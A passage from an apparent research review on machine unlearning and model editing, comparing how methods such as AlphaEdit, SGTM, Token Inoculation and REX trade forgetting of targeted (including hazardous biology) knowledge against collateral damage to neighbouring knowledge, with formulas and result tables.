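In the fine-tuning experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, invented names did more damage for a comparable amount of new text when their hidden states were closer to those of real cities. This separates the effect of similarity inside the model from the effect of two facts appearing in the same passage, but not from the effect of similar spelling, because the names resembled real cities only through shared pieces of words.

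Together with the paragraph experiments, these results suggest that shared text affects damage partly through the overlap it creates inside the model. Wu and colleagues changed the text without measuring this overlap, and Kaplan and colleagues measured it without varying whether facts appeared together, so neither experiment tests the whole path from shared text to overlap to damage.

### Which of the target facts survive

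Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, use co-occurrence to predict which target facts survive unlearning, not which neighbouring facts are damaged. Their work still helps check whether a predictor works the same way across methods.

Their framework, SKEB, starts from a graph that connects people, places and events mentioned together in a text. One graph covers the Harry Potter books and the other covers Wikipedia articles on US senators from 2000 to 2010. The most useful of their measures scores each prompt as follows:

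score = Σ (number of times the prompt names n) × 0.85^(steps from n to the nearest prominent name)

The sum is over all the names in the prompt. A prompt that mentions Harry, who is a prominent character, and someone two steps from the nearest prominent character scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After the method that Eldan and Russinovich used on Harry Potter, which trains a model to give generic answers, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing outputs on the retain set, the correlations were negative in all four models on both subjects, between −0.14 and −0.25.

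Shah and colleagues suggest this happens because well-connected facts share weights with many other target facts. Gradient ascent would then change those weights repeatedly, while training on generic answers would leave them mostly unchanged. They contrast this with work such as *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk and colleagues, 2026), which they read as treating popular, well-connected knowledge as harder to remove in general. If Shah and colleagues are right, no single measure of the original model can predict which knowledge survives without accounting for the unlearning method.

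The effect is modest, however. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers. The positive correlation after generic training may also persist because that method removed little knowledge. In the largest model, it lowered the share of correct answers about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%.

The score is mostly a count of names, since even a name three steps from a prominent one adds 0.61. Before unlearning, extra names probably help a model find the right answer. After gradient ascent on text full of the same names, they could act as triggers and hinder the model instead, as Dang and colleagues argue for other methods. The correlation would then change sign regardless of how the model had stored the facts.

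Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise or lower the prompts' scores without changing the question, and they present the resulting changes in recall as causal evidence. That test changes the names in the prompt, not the model, so it can't distinguish their explanation from the trigger account.

Some of their other figures don't fit a negative relationship. Before the rewriting, models unlearned with gradient ascent answered 13% of the selected low-scoring prompts correctly and 37% of the high-scoring ones, the reverse of what we would expect from a negative correlation. Prompts that claim authority, such as that of a school records official, had the highest average scores of any phrasing. Yet after gradient ascent, every model answered them correctly more often than direct questions on both subjects, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The authority phrasing itself doesn't seem to explain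 this, because in their regression it lowers recall when the score is held constant.

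## How much damage better methods avoid

Knowing which knowledge a method is likely to damage doesn't show whether a better method could spare it. The damage that a model's structure makes unavoidable is the least that any method could cause for a given amount of forgetting. Nobody knows that minimum, but every method researchers test gives an upper bound on it.

Suppose method A makes a model forget a subject and lowers its score on a neighbouring subject by 10 points. Method B achieves the same forgetting in the same model but lowers that score by only 2 points. The model's structure therefore forced at most 2 of the 10 points lost with method A. Even those 2 may be avoidable, because an untried method might cause no loss. So even if every known method causes some damage, that doesn't prove the damage is unavoidable. ROME's corrected code is an extreme example of method B, because it prevented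 a collapse that the original code caused with the same model and the same facts.

The argument depends on A and B removing the same amount of knowledge, because a method that removes less usually does less damage. The bound also holds if B removes more than A and still does less damage.

The least damage that any method causes is informative about the original model only if the methods also make fairly small changes to the model and teach it little. A developer who retrained the model from scratch without the forget set would lose only what the forget set alone had taught, however the original model stored its knowledge. Methods that reteach the damaged subject raise the same problem to a lesser degree, since the model may store the subject separately the second time.

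### Keeping edits away from protected keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on MEMIT and tries to prevent damage from overlapping keys directly. MEMIT gives up some accuracy on old facts to fit the new ones, while AlphaEdit allows only changes that preserve the outputs for a protected set of keys.

The columns of a matrix K₀ hold the protected keys, which the researchers take from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They break K₀K₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the protected keys use it. The matrix Û collects the directions with eigenvalues close to zero, and the projection is

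P = ÛÛᵀ

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along these unused directions, which form the null space of the protected keys. Any update of the form ΔP then has no effect on those keys:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The complete update for a batch of new facts is

RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ and R have the same meaning as in MEMIT and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The K_p term discourages changes to earlier edits but doesn't rule them out.

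An edit can avoid damaging another fact even when their keys overlap. For example, the keys (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) from earlier have a cosine of 0.36. If the second key is protected, the edit can use only the part of the first key that is perpendicular to it. That part has 93% of the first key's length, which is enough for the edit, and the second fact doesn't change. At this layer, damage to a single protected fact is unavoidable only if its key points in the same direction as the edited fact's key, as with two facts about the same subject.

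Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often each model preferred the new fact afterwards, and how often it preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects:

| Model | Method | New fact preferred | Right answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 83.1% → 63.6% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 83.1% → 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7% | 78.5% → 60.5% |
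| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 78.5% → 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 89.5% → 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 89.5% → 67.9% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit come closest to equal editing success in GPT-J. Scores on neighbouring subjects fell by 19.5 points there with MEMIT and 7.6 with AlphaEdit, so at least 11.8 points, or about 60% of MEMIT's damage, were avoidable. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit had much higher editing success and also did better on neighbouring subjects, so the comparison still gives a lower bound on avoidable damage. But MEMIT's scores there are close enough to 50% to suggest that it had largely broken the model, so much of AlphaEdit's advantage may come from avoiding that collapse.

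The damage that remains under AlphaEdit may also be avoidable. The method's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which may not include a neighbouring subject's key. The guarantee is also approximate. With 100,000 keys in a space of about 16,000 dimensions, as in GPT-J, the keys may leave no direction entirely unused, so AlphaEdit counts any direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these experiments and came within about a point of the original scores for neighbouring subjects. They also tested newer models. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 took up 99.8% of the edits, and its score for neighbours fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. Gemma 2 2B took up only 45%, and its score for neighbours fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the method suits Gemma 2's architecture poorly,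 because the model rescales the output of each feed-forward part, which breaks the method's assumption that a weight change has a proportional effect.

They also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent free text, and could not determine whether the editing or the released code caused this. The scores above only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they might not reflect this kind of damage.

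### When the protected keys fill the space

Protecting more keys leaves fewer directions for new edits. For a single edit with no earlier ones, AlphaEdit's formula reduces to

actual change in the target's value = intended change × s / (1 + s)

where s is the squared length of Pk, the part of the target's key k that lies in unused directions. If s is 9, the target receives 90% of the intended change, and if s is 0.1, it receives 9%. If the protected keys use every direction, P is zero and the edit does nothing. Filling the space should therefore cause edits to fail, and not damage the protected facts.

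The limit of O-Edit, the method in which Cai and Cao make successive updates perpendicular to one another, is easier to calculate. Each edit reserves one more direction in the space of values, which has 4,096 dimensions in the two models they tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A stricter version, O-Edit+, removes all overlap between updates, so it would run out of directions after at most 4,096 single edits, and probably sooner, because it also avoids directions that matter for ordinary Wikipedia text.

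Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit with up to 10,000 edits. After 5,000, the share of cases in which the new fact won had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested. They suggest that the null space was full. But after 10,000 edits, the share was back up to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3 8B. More edits can't free up space, so a full null space is a poor explanation, at least for GPT-J. Such similar scores in four models could also come from a fault in the test at that stage, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is genuine.

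Llama 3 8B's general skills did decline over the longer run, with its MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound risky, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Reading comprehension collapsed over the same period, so the XSTest drop isn't evidence that editing damaged refusal in particular.

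### Removing what the target shares with other text

AlphaEdit needs a sample of what to protect. CIR, the method in Sondej and Yang's *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025), instead tries to find what is specific to the target. An unlearning step combines the hidden state going into a weight matrix with a vector for the output. CIR removes common directions from each before calculating the update. It finds them with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

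Suppose a hazardous text has the hidden state (3, 1, 0) and a harmless one has (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 9, almost as large as it can be for vectors of that length, so an unlearning step against one strongly affects the other. Removing the shared first coordinate from the hazardous state leaves (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with the harmless state is zero. The step then doesn't affect the harmless text, but it can't remove any target knowledge that depends on the shared coordinate. CIR protects adjacent knowledge only if the directions it removes include those that the adjacent knowledge shares with the target.

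Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous facts in Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the hidden states behind harmful answers. Their main comparison measures how durable the forgetting is, so it doesn't show how much damage each method does for the same amount of forgetting. They also report that CIR doesn't disturb general performance, but an average can hide a large loss in one subject, as the MMLU average did with virology.

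### Repairing the neighbours afterwards

Cheng and colleagues treat adjacent and remote knowledge separately. They first raise the error on the forget set as far as possible while holding the error on remote examples at its original level. They leave adjacent examples out of this stage because these would pull against the forgetting. In the second stage, they train on the adjacent examples to restore them, but remove from each training step the part that would change the average error on the forget set or the remote examples:

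step = g − (projection of g onto the forget and remote gradients)

where g is the gradient for the adjacent examples.

With this projection, the average error on the forget set stayed level, as intended, but the model began to answer more of the forget set correctly again. Restoring the adjacent examples also restored the forgotten examples most like them, while error on the rest rose enough to keep the average constant. Suppose four forgotten items each have an error of 3. After the repair, two have an error of 0.1 and two have 5.9. The average is still 3, but the model has probably recovered two of the four.

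Any comparison at matched forgetting can therefore mislead, because two models with the same average error can retain very different amounts of knowledge. The recovery also followed similarity between individual examples, which is evidence that the overlap is fairly specific.

To prevent the recovery, Cheng and colleagues add a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of errors. They sort the errors before and after, pair them in order, and average the squared differences:

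W₂² = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

In the invented example, each error has moved by 2.9, so the penalty is 8.41 even though the average hasn't changed. The full method reportedly keeps more of the adjacent examples than earlier methods without reducing the forgetting. But the repair trains on those examples, so some of the improvement may come from reteaching them to the model.

### Forgetting entangled examples less

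A third approach varies the strength of unlearning by example. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE-PC, which measures the cosine similarity between each forget-set example and the average of the retain set, then unlearns the more similar examples less strongly. It does this because a model trained without the forget set would still answer some of the forget-set questions correctly, by generalising from the retain set. EAGLE-PC also has a language model estimate how such a retrained model would respond, and penalises forgetting beyond that point.

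On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, adding EAGLE-PC to an existing method raised forget quality from 0.088 to 0.793 and utility from 0.416 to 0.426. Forgetting was not matched, but both scores improved. The utility gain is only 0.01, so this comparison shows very little avoidable damage. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences from a model that never saw the forgotten authors. Neither value indicates a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold, so the gain in forget quality is also less dramatic than it looks.

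Unlearning entangled examples less aggressively makes sense for privacy, where the goal is to match a model that never saw the data. It makes less sense for hazardous knowledge, which the developer wants gone even if the model could have inferred it from harmless text. A method that avoids damage by leaving the entangled part of the target in place doesn't show that the model stored the target separately from the knowledge it should keep.

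### Pairs of hazardous and harmless questions

Dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate science and attacks, is a harder test because the text to protect is so close to the target. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, applies the null-space idea to it. The protected set consists of harmless questions, each written as the counterpart of a hazardous one. If the columns of V are the main directions in the hidden states of these questions, the update becomes

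ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

which has no effect along any of the protected directions. One version of the method uses this constraint while training the model to make errors on hazardous text. Another makes a single calculated change to the weights, without training.

Ronchetti also measured how quickly the protected directions fill the space. In four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, covering 95% of the variation took an average of 4.0% of the dimensions for 10 harmless questions, 16.0% for 100, and 26.6% for 500. Covering 99% of the variation in 500 questions took 59%. The share of dimensions used grows more slowly than the number of questions. But the free dimensions are useful only if the hazardous knowledge extends into them, and counting dimensions can't establish that.

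The unlearning results are less encouraging. The method substantially lowered hazardous cybersecurity scores mainly in Granite 4.2 3B, where these are the scores on WMDP and MMLU:

| Version | Variation protected | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | WMDP margin lost | MMLU margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 38.4% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Training | 90% | 28.5% | 32.4% | 74% | 73% |
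| Training | 95% | 28.1% | 32.3% | 77% | 73% |
| Training | 99% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 38% | 33% |
| Single calculation | 90% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 72% | 64% |
| Single calculation | 95% | 31.5% | 41.1% | 52% | 41% |
| Single calculation | 99% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 18% | 16% |

The margin is the score above the 25% expected from guessing. Granite lost nearly the same share of its margin on general knowledge as on the target, so the forgetting was hardly selective. Granite's structure may not have forced this loss, because the protected questions came from dual-use fields and nothing specifically protected the other subjects in MMLU.

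Ronchetti's main measure of harmless knowledge stayed above 99% in all these runs, including those where MMLU scores collapsed. It counts how often the model attempts to answer a harmless question instead of refusing, whether or not the attempt is correct. The paper also reports no change in this measure for training without any projection, so the measure gives no evidence that the projection prevented damage.

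### Marking hazardous knowledge

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, leave the hazardous knowledge in the model. Their method, Token Inoculation, first trains the model on biology papers in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. It then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The provider never supplies the marker in normal use. Lee and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through the provider's service and don't have its weights.

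These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, in percent. The first two columns use multiple-choice questions, and the last two use written answers to virology questions:

| Method | Hazardous biology, correct | Biology, virology and non-science subjects, correct | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 34.3 | 0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
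| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 24.7 | 0 |
| NPO | 44.8 | 50.3 | 5.4 | 0 |

Token Inoculation and RMU are the most closely matched on the hazardous questions. RMU scores 22.9%, about what guessing would give. Token Inoculation scores five points lower because refusals count as wrong answers, not because it forgot more. Judging by their combined scores, Token Inoculation kept about 90% of the original accuracy on multiple-choice virology, while RMU kept about two-thirds. If refusing counts as forgetting, at least two-thirds of RMU's damage to virology was therefore avoidable.

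Refusal training alone uses the same refusals without the marked answers, but it isn't a matched comparison because it also refused far more of the hazardous questions. Its results varied widely between runs too. To address the mismatch, Lee and colleagues tried many settings of each method. At the hazardous-question scores that Token Inoculation covers, it kept more harmless knowledge than the other methods did at any setting.

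Some of this advantage may come from the training data. Token Inoculation was trained on 2,000 questions in the same multiple-choice format as the test, while RMU was trained on running text. For the written-answer test, the researchers retrained Token Inoculation in the new format but reused the existing RMU model. Token Inoculation also causes damage of its own, refusing 30% of the virology questions.

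Overlap between two subjects in a two-dimensional plot of a model's hidden states is weak evidence that they must change together. Lee and colleagues plotted the questions along the two directions in which their hidden states varied most, and 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous questions. Yet refusal training alone led the model to refuse 97 of the 166 multiple-choice virology questions, while Token Inoculation led it to refuse only 33. The two groups could be better separated in the other 5,118 dimensions, which the plot omits.

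### Clean removal or suppression

The least damage at a given level of forgetting is evidence about how knowledge is stored only if forgetting removes the target knowledge from the model. If forgetting only stops the answers, the least damage depends on how well the model can distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. For example, a model with a perfect filter would refuse every hazardous question and answer the harmless ones as before. Any test of its answers would show complete forgetting and no damage, even if hazardous and harmless virology used exactly the same weights.

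Both dual-use methods appear to work mostly in this second way. Token Inoculation keeps the knowledge by design. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning cut Qwen3.5 4B's compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but the model's score on hazardous multiple-choice questions only fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal without erasing the facts. SmolLM3 3B almost never refused before or after the training. The training seems to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, and to have little effect on refusal in a model that lacks one.

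Keeping hazardous knowledge may even help a model refuse selectively. Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers among the marked examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. Training on wrong answers could have harmed the models in other ways, so the knowledge itself may not be the cause. If it is, erasing it would make it harder for a model to recognise which questions to refuse.

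Other unlearning methods may also suppress knowledge instead of removing it, since *RepSelect* (2026) reports that knowledge they appear to remove can often be recovered. RMU's low damage is open to the same doubt because RMU probably blocks access to knowledge in later layers instead of deleting it. AlphaEdit's result in GPT-J is a firmer bound because an edit only has to change an answer, whether or not the old fact survives in the model. That bound applies to overwriting individual facts, and there is no equally well-matched figure for removing a whole subject.

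## Experiments that change how a model stores knowledge

To test whether storing knowledge more separately would reduce collateral damage, researchers have to change the model while keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed. Comparing unlearning methods on one model can't answer this question, though it can show that a better method avoids some damage.

The earlier paper *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) kept the model fixed and varied the data. It divided the training examples into forget and retain sets whose hidden states had low, medium or high overlap, and every method it tested did worse when the overlap was high. But each division also gave the model different examples to forget, and some examples may be harder to forget for other reasons.

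### Gradient routing

To change how a model stores its knowledge, researchers need some control over which weights learn from which text. Ordinary training works backwards from the error on a text to calculate a gradient for each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply these gradients by masks that depend on the text. For a component v that feeds into components u,

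routed gradient at v = Σ_u α_vu × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If one α is 0, the model can't learn anything from the text through that connection. The masks affect only learning, so the model still uses all its weights to predict the text.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and penalized large values. A second decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could rebuild the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary autoencoder trained on one group of digits also encodes the other group well, so the separation came from the routing.

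In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the training updates for the word "California" through a single number in the hidden state. That number also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once part of the network has developed a feature that helps predict "California", the feature also helps predict related text, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from and doesn't develop the same feature.

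They also used routing to remove knowledge. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 virology tokens to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers and deleted those units after training. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general educational text. The deletion therefore did at least as much harm outside virology as inside it. After a little further training on both kinds of text, the increases fell to 0.18 and 0.03.

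Most of the general damage was therefore temporary. Removing these units disrupted the rest of the network because it had never operated without them, but it could soon function without them. An experimenter who stopped after the deletion might have concluded that virology and general knowledge were inseparable in this model.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the training so that the rest of the network learns to do without the designated part. Their version is called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in every layer for biology. Training then treats articles in three ways:

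- For biology articles, the model uses all its weights to predict the text, but only the set-aside weights learn from it.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the set-aside weights are off, so the rest of the network has to predict the text alone.
- For the remaining articles, training is normal and can change every weight.

After training, the developer zeroes the set-aside weights. The earlier method blocks gradients inside the network, which also alters what other weights learn. SGTM instead calculates all the gradients normally and then masks out those for the protected weights.

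Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtering, which leaves the biology articles out of training. At any given loss on other subjects, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than the filtered model. One reason is that filtering misses biology in articles with other labels, while absorption draws some of it into the set-aside weights. In a smaller test that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish left the model with about as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens normally would. SGTM made training on general knowledge about 5% or 6% slower.

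Results from the filtered model also support the idea that a model trained without any biology articles would learn less about neighbouring subjects. The filtered model ended with a higher loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science than a model trained on everything, even though it spent more of its training on those subjects.

### Six models with different amounts of overlap

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to make models that differ in how separately they store biology knowledge. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text, using ordinary training first and SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps. They put the SGTM steps last because even a few earlier in training would have separated biology strongly through absorption. They never deleted the weights set aside for biology, so all six models still had their biology knowledge when unlearning began.

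To check that the models really differed, they averaged each text sample's final-layer hidden states and scaled the result to length one. Each sample then became a point, and each subject a cloud of points. Their first measure of overlap, the variance entanglement score, comes from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*:

score = (variance within the two clouds) / (variance between their centres)

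A high score means the clouds are wide compared with the distance between them. If training doubles the distance between their centres without changing their width, the variance between the clouds quadruples and the score falls to a quarter. The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, transforms the points so that differences in the clouds' shape also affect their average positions, then compares those averages. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move along each line to match the other.

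On all three measures, biology moved away from the retained subjects as the share of masked steps rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fall into two groups of three, one more entangled than the other. Biology also moved away from the adjacent subjects, about two-thirds as far. The adjacent and retained subjects, which training had treated alike, moved apart slightly, a quarter to a third as far as biology and the retained subjects did.

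### Damage at the same level of forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then had every model unlearn biology with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) lowers the error on retained text and raises it on biology, minimising

(error on retained text) − λ × (weighted error on biology)

where λ sets the balance between the two. Each biology token has the weight p^0.1, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.93 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.63, so training concentrates slightly on what the model knows best. The other two methods are RMU and weight divergence regularization (WDR), which moves the weights away from their original values while training on retained text.

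The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table compares the least entangled models with the one that had no masked training:

| Method | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
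| WDR | about 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | lower, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear order |

The data and methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the differences between them. WGA gives the clearest result, because the damage it causes splits the models into the same two groups as the overlap measures do. If storage made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three least entangled models were also the three least damaged. That is fairly good evidence from six models, but the agreement between the three methods adds less than three independent tests would, because all three used the same models. One exception is that, under RMU, the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the least entangled group.

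The weaker effect under WDR makes sense because WDR never uses the biology articles. It disturbs the whole network and relies on further training to restore the retained knowledge, so much of its damage is probably unrelated to how the model stores biology knowledge.

None of the methods trained on adjacent articles, so direct protection can't explain the result for adjacent knowledge under WGA. Under RMU, the damage to adjacent knowledge was too small for the researchers to rank the models. They treat this as a limit of the measurement, not as evidence that entanglement has no effect there.

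The choice of method affected damage to retained knowledge much more than the choice of model. Going from the most to the least entangled model reduced WDR's damage by less than a quarter, whereas switching from WDR to RMU reduced it about a hundredfold. By the least-damage argument, roughly 99% of WDR's damage was avoidable at this level of forgetting, even in the most entangled model. The true share may be lower, because RMU probably blocks access to knowledge instead of removing it.

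### What else the training may have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change properties of a model other than entanglement. The most obvious is localisation, since SGTM was designed to concentrate a subject in a small part of the network. Unlearning may do less damage in the masked models because the biology knowledge is in one place, even if what remains shared is just as important as before.

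The models may also have learned biology less well. With masking in every step, the biology articles could change only one attention head and 64 feed-forward units per layer. The researchers measured each model against its own starting loss, but if the knowledge was weaker, raising the loss by 0.4 might still require a smaller change to the weights, which would do less damage elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether overlap fell in the layers RMU changed (5 to 7 of 16), because all three measures use the final layer. A model could add a signal in its late layers that marks a text as biology, which would separate the clouds without separating the underlying knowledge.

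Applying the same masked training to another subject, such as geography, and then unlearning biology could narrow this down. If the damage fell by as much as before, the training procedure would be responsible, rather than the separation of biology in particular. Training several models at each share of masked steps would also help, because the five repetitions of each unlearning run don't show how much such models would differ from one another.

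The experiments also covered only one subject, used models far smaller than the ones developers release, and measured prediction loss instead of answers to questions. The results are the most direct evidence so far that how a model stores knowledge affects collateral damage, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model.

### Whether knowing the location helps

Researchers use localisation tests to check whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps them change it. If an edit works equally well in many places, the damage it causes depends on what other knowledge is stored at the edited location, which may not be where the model stored the fact.

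*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this for ROME with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing estimated how much information about each fact each layer carried. The researchers then edited the fact at different layers and scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means the largest possible improvement. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits did slightly worse where tracing had found more of the fact, with a correlation of −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

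These figures alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was still unexplained. The results were similar when they scored edits by how little they changed the answers about similar subjects, so tracing didn't help much to predict that kind of collateral damage either.

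The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. ROME can insert a new answer without locating the old one.

Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. *SoK*, apparently describing their work, reports that updating randomly chosen regions of a model was as effective as updating the regions that localisation had identified. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as only one input in choosing which weights to update.

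A better account of how the model recalls facts might still help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares layers chosen by causal tracing and a similar method with layers chosen by hand because earlier research had linked them to looking up facts. Its hypothesis is that changing the look-up stage should be more robust than changing the later stage where the model extracts the answer, which may leave the knowledge in the hidden states.

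### Knowledge stored in known weights

All these tests rely on estimates of where the knowledge is stored, so a poor result could mean that location doesn't matter or that the estimate was wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing where the facts will be stored before the model learns them.

Researchers taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters personal details, such as email addresses and birth cities, about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights subject to masking, with no overlap between groups. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. The task was to make the models forget people from three groups while retaining what they had learned about people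 from the other three.

Boglioni and colleagues measured whether a method changed the right weights by scoring every weight on the size or direction of its change. They then calculated the probability that a random weight assigned to the forgotten groups scored higher than a random weight from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods, SimNPO, reached 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. SimNPO mostly changed other parts of the network, yet it stopped the model from giving the answers almost as thoroughly as a method that was given the right weights and changed only those.

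The informed method used a simple training objective but preserved the retained details well and did little harm to general skills. The forgotten email addresses were also less likely to return after further training. Knowing exactly where facts are stored therefore seems to help, at least in a model where training has kept the two sets of facts apart. This doesn't contradict the results for causal tracing, because causal tracing may be a poor guide to the relevant weights.

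The failures of existing methods are more informative about entanglement. AlphaEdit could not selectively remove details about one set of people, and stronger settings lowered recall of the details meant to be forgotten and those meant to be kept almost equally. Some methods also did badly when both sets contained the same type of detail, so Boglioni and colleagues used different types, such as email addresses in one set and phone numbers in the other.

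Similar hidden states can explain this joint damage. Shared storage can't, because training had written the two sets of details into different weights. Those weights were scattered individually across the network, so details from every group still passed through the same units and layers. A question about one person's email address probably produces much the same hidden state as a question about another's, and an edit keyed to one would then affect both.

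The low precision scores may, however, exaggerate how badly these methods would miss naturally stored knowledge, because ordinary training is unlikely to store facts in scattered individual weights, and methods that select whole matrices could hardly have matched such a pattern. The researchers also checked precision inside the selected components and found it was no better.

### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

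SGTM requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method meant to achieve a similar separation in an already trained model. REX applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, such as 8 of 256 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

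REX first compares how often each expert processes text on the hazardous subject with how often it processes general text. In every layer, it creates new experts by copying the eight with the largest difference, and weakens the originals. In the next stage of training, text on the hazardous subject can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the original ones, which must work without the new ones. Additional penalties train the router to send the hazardous subject to the new experts and keep general text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light form of RMU to the remaining model.

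The separation was partial. In the three models Jin and colleagues tested, deleting the experts without RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from between 78.9% and 83.4% to between 62.9% and 70.2%. In Intern-S2, the drop depended on which experts were deleted. Deleting these experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%.

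To see what the relocation added, the researchers applied the same RMU step directly to the original models. These are the results for biology, in percent. The last column gives the score after the same amount of ordinary further training, with life-science material left out:

| Model | Version | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Hazardous biology after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
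| Qwen3.5 | RMU alone | 41.6 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | REX | 32.4 | 77.2 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | Original | 83.4 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Intern-S2 | RMU alone | 33.3 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Intern-S2 | REX | 29.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Original | 78.9 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 | RMU alone | 48.5 | 72.2 | 71.5 |
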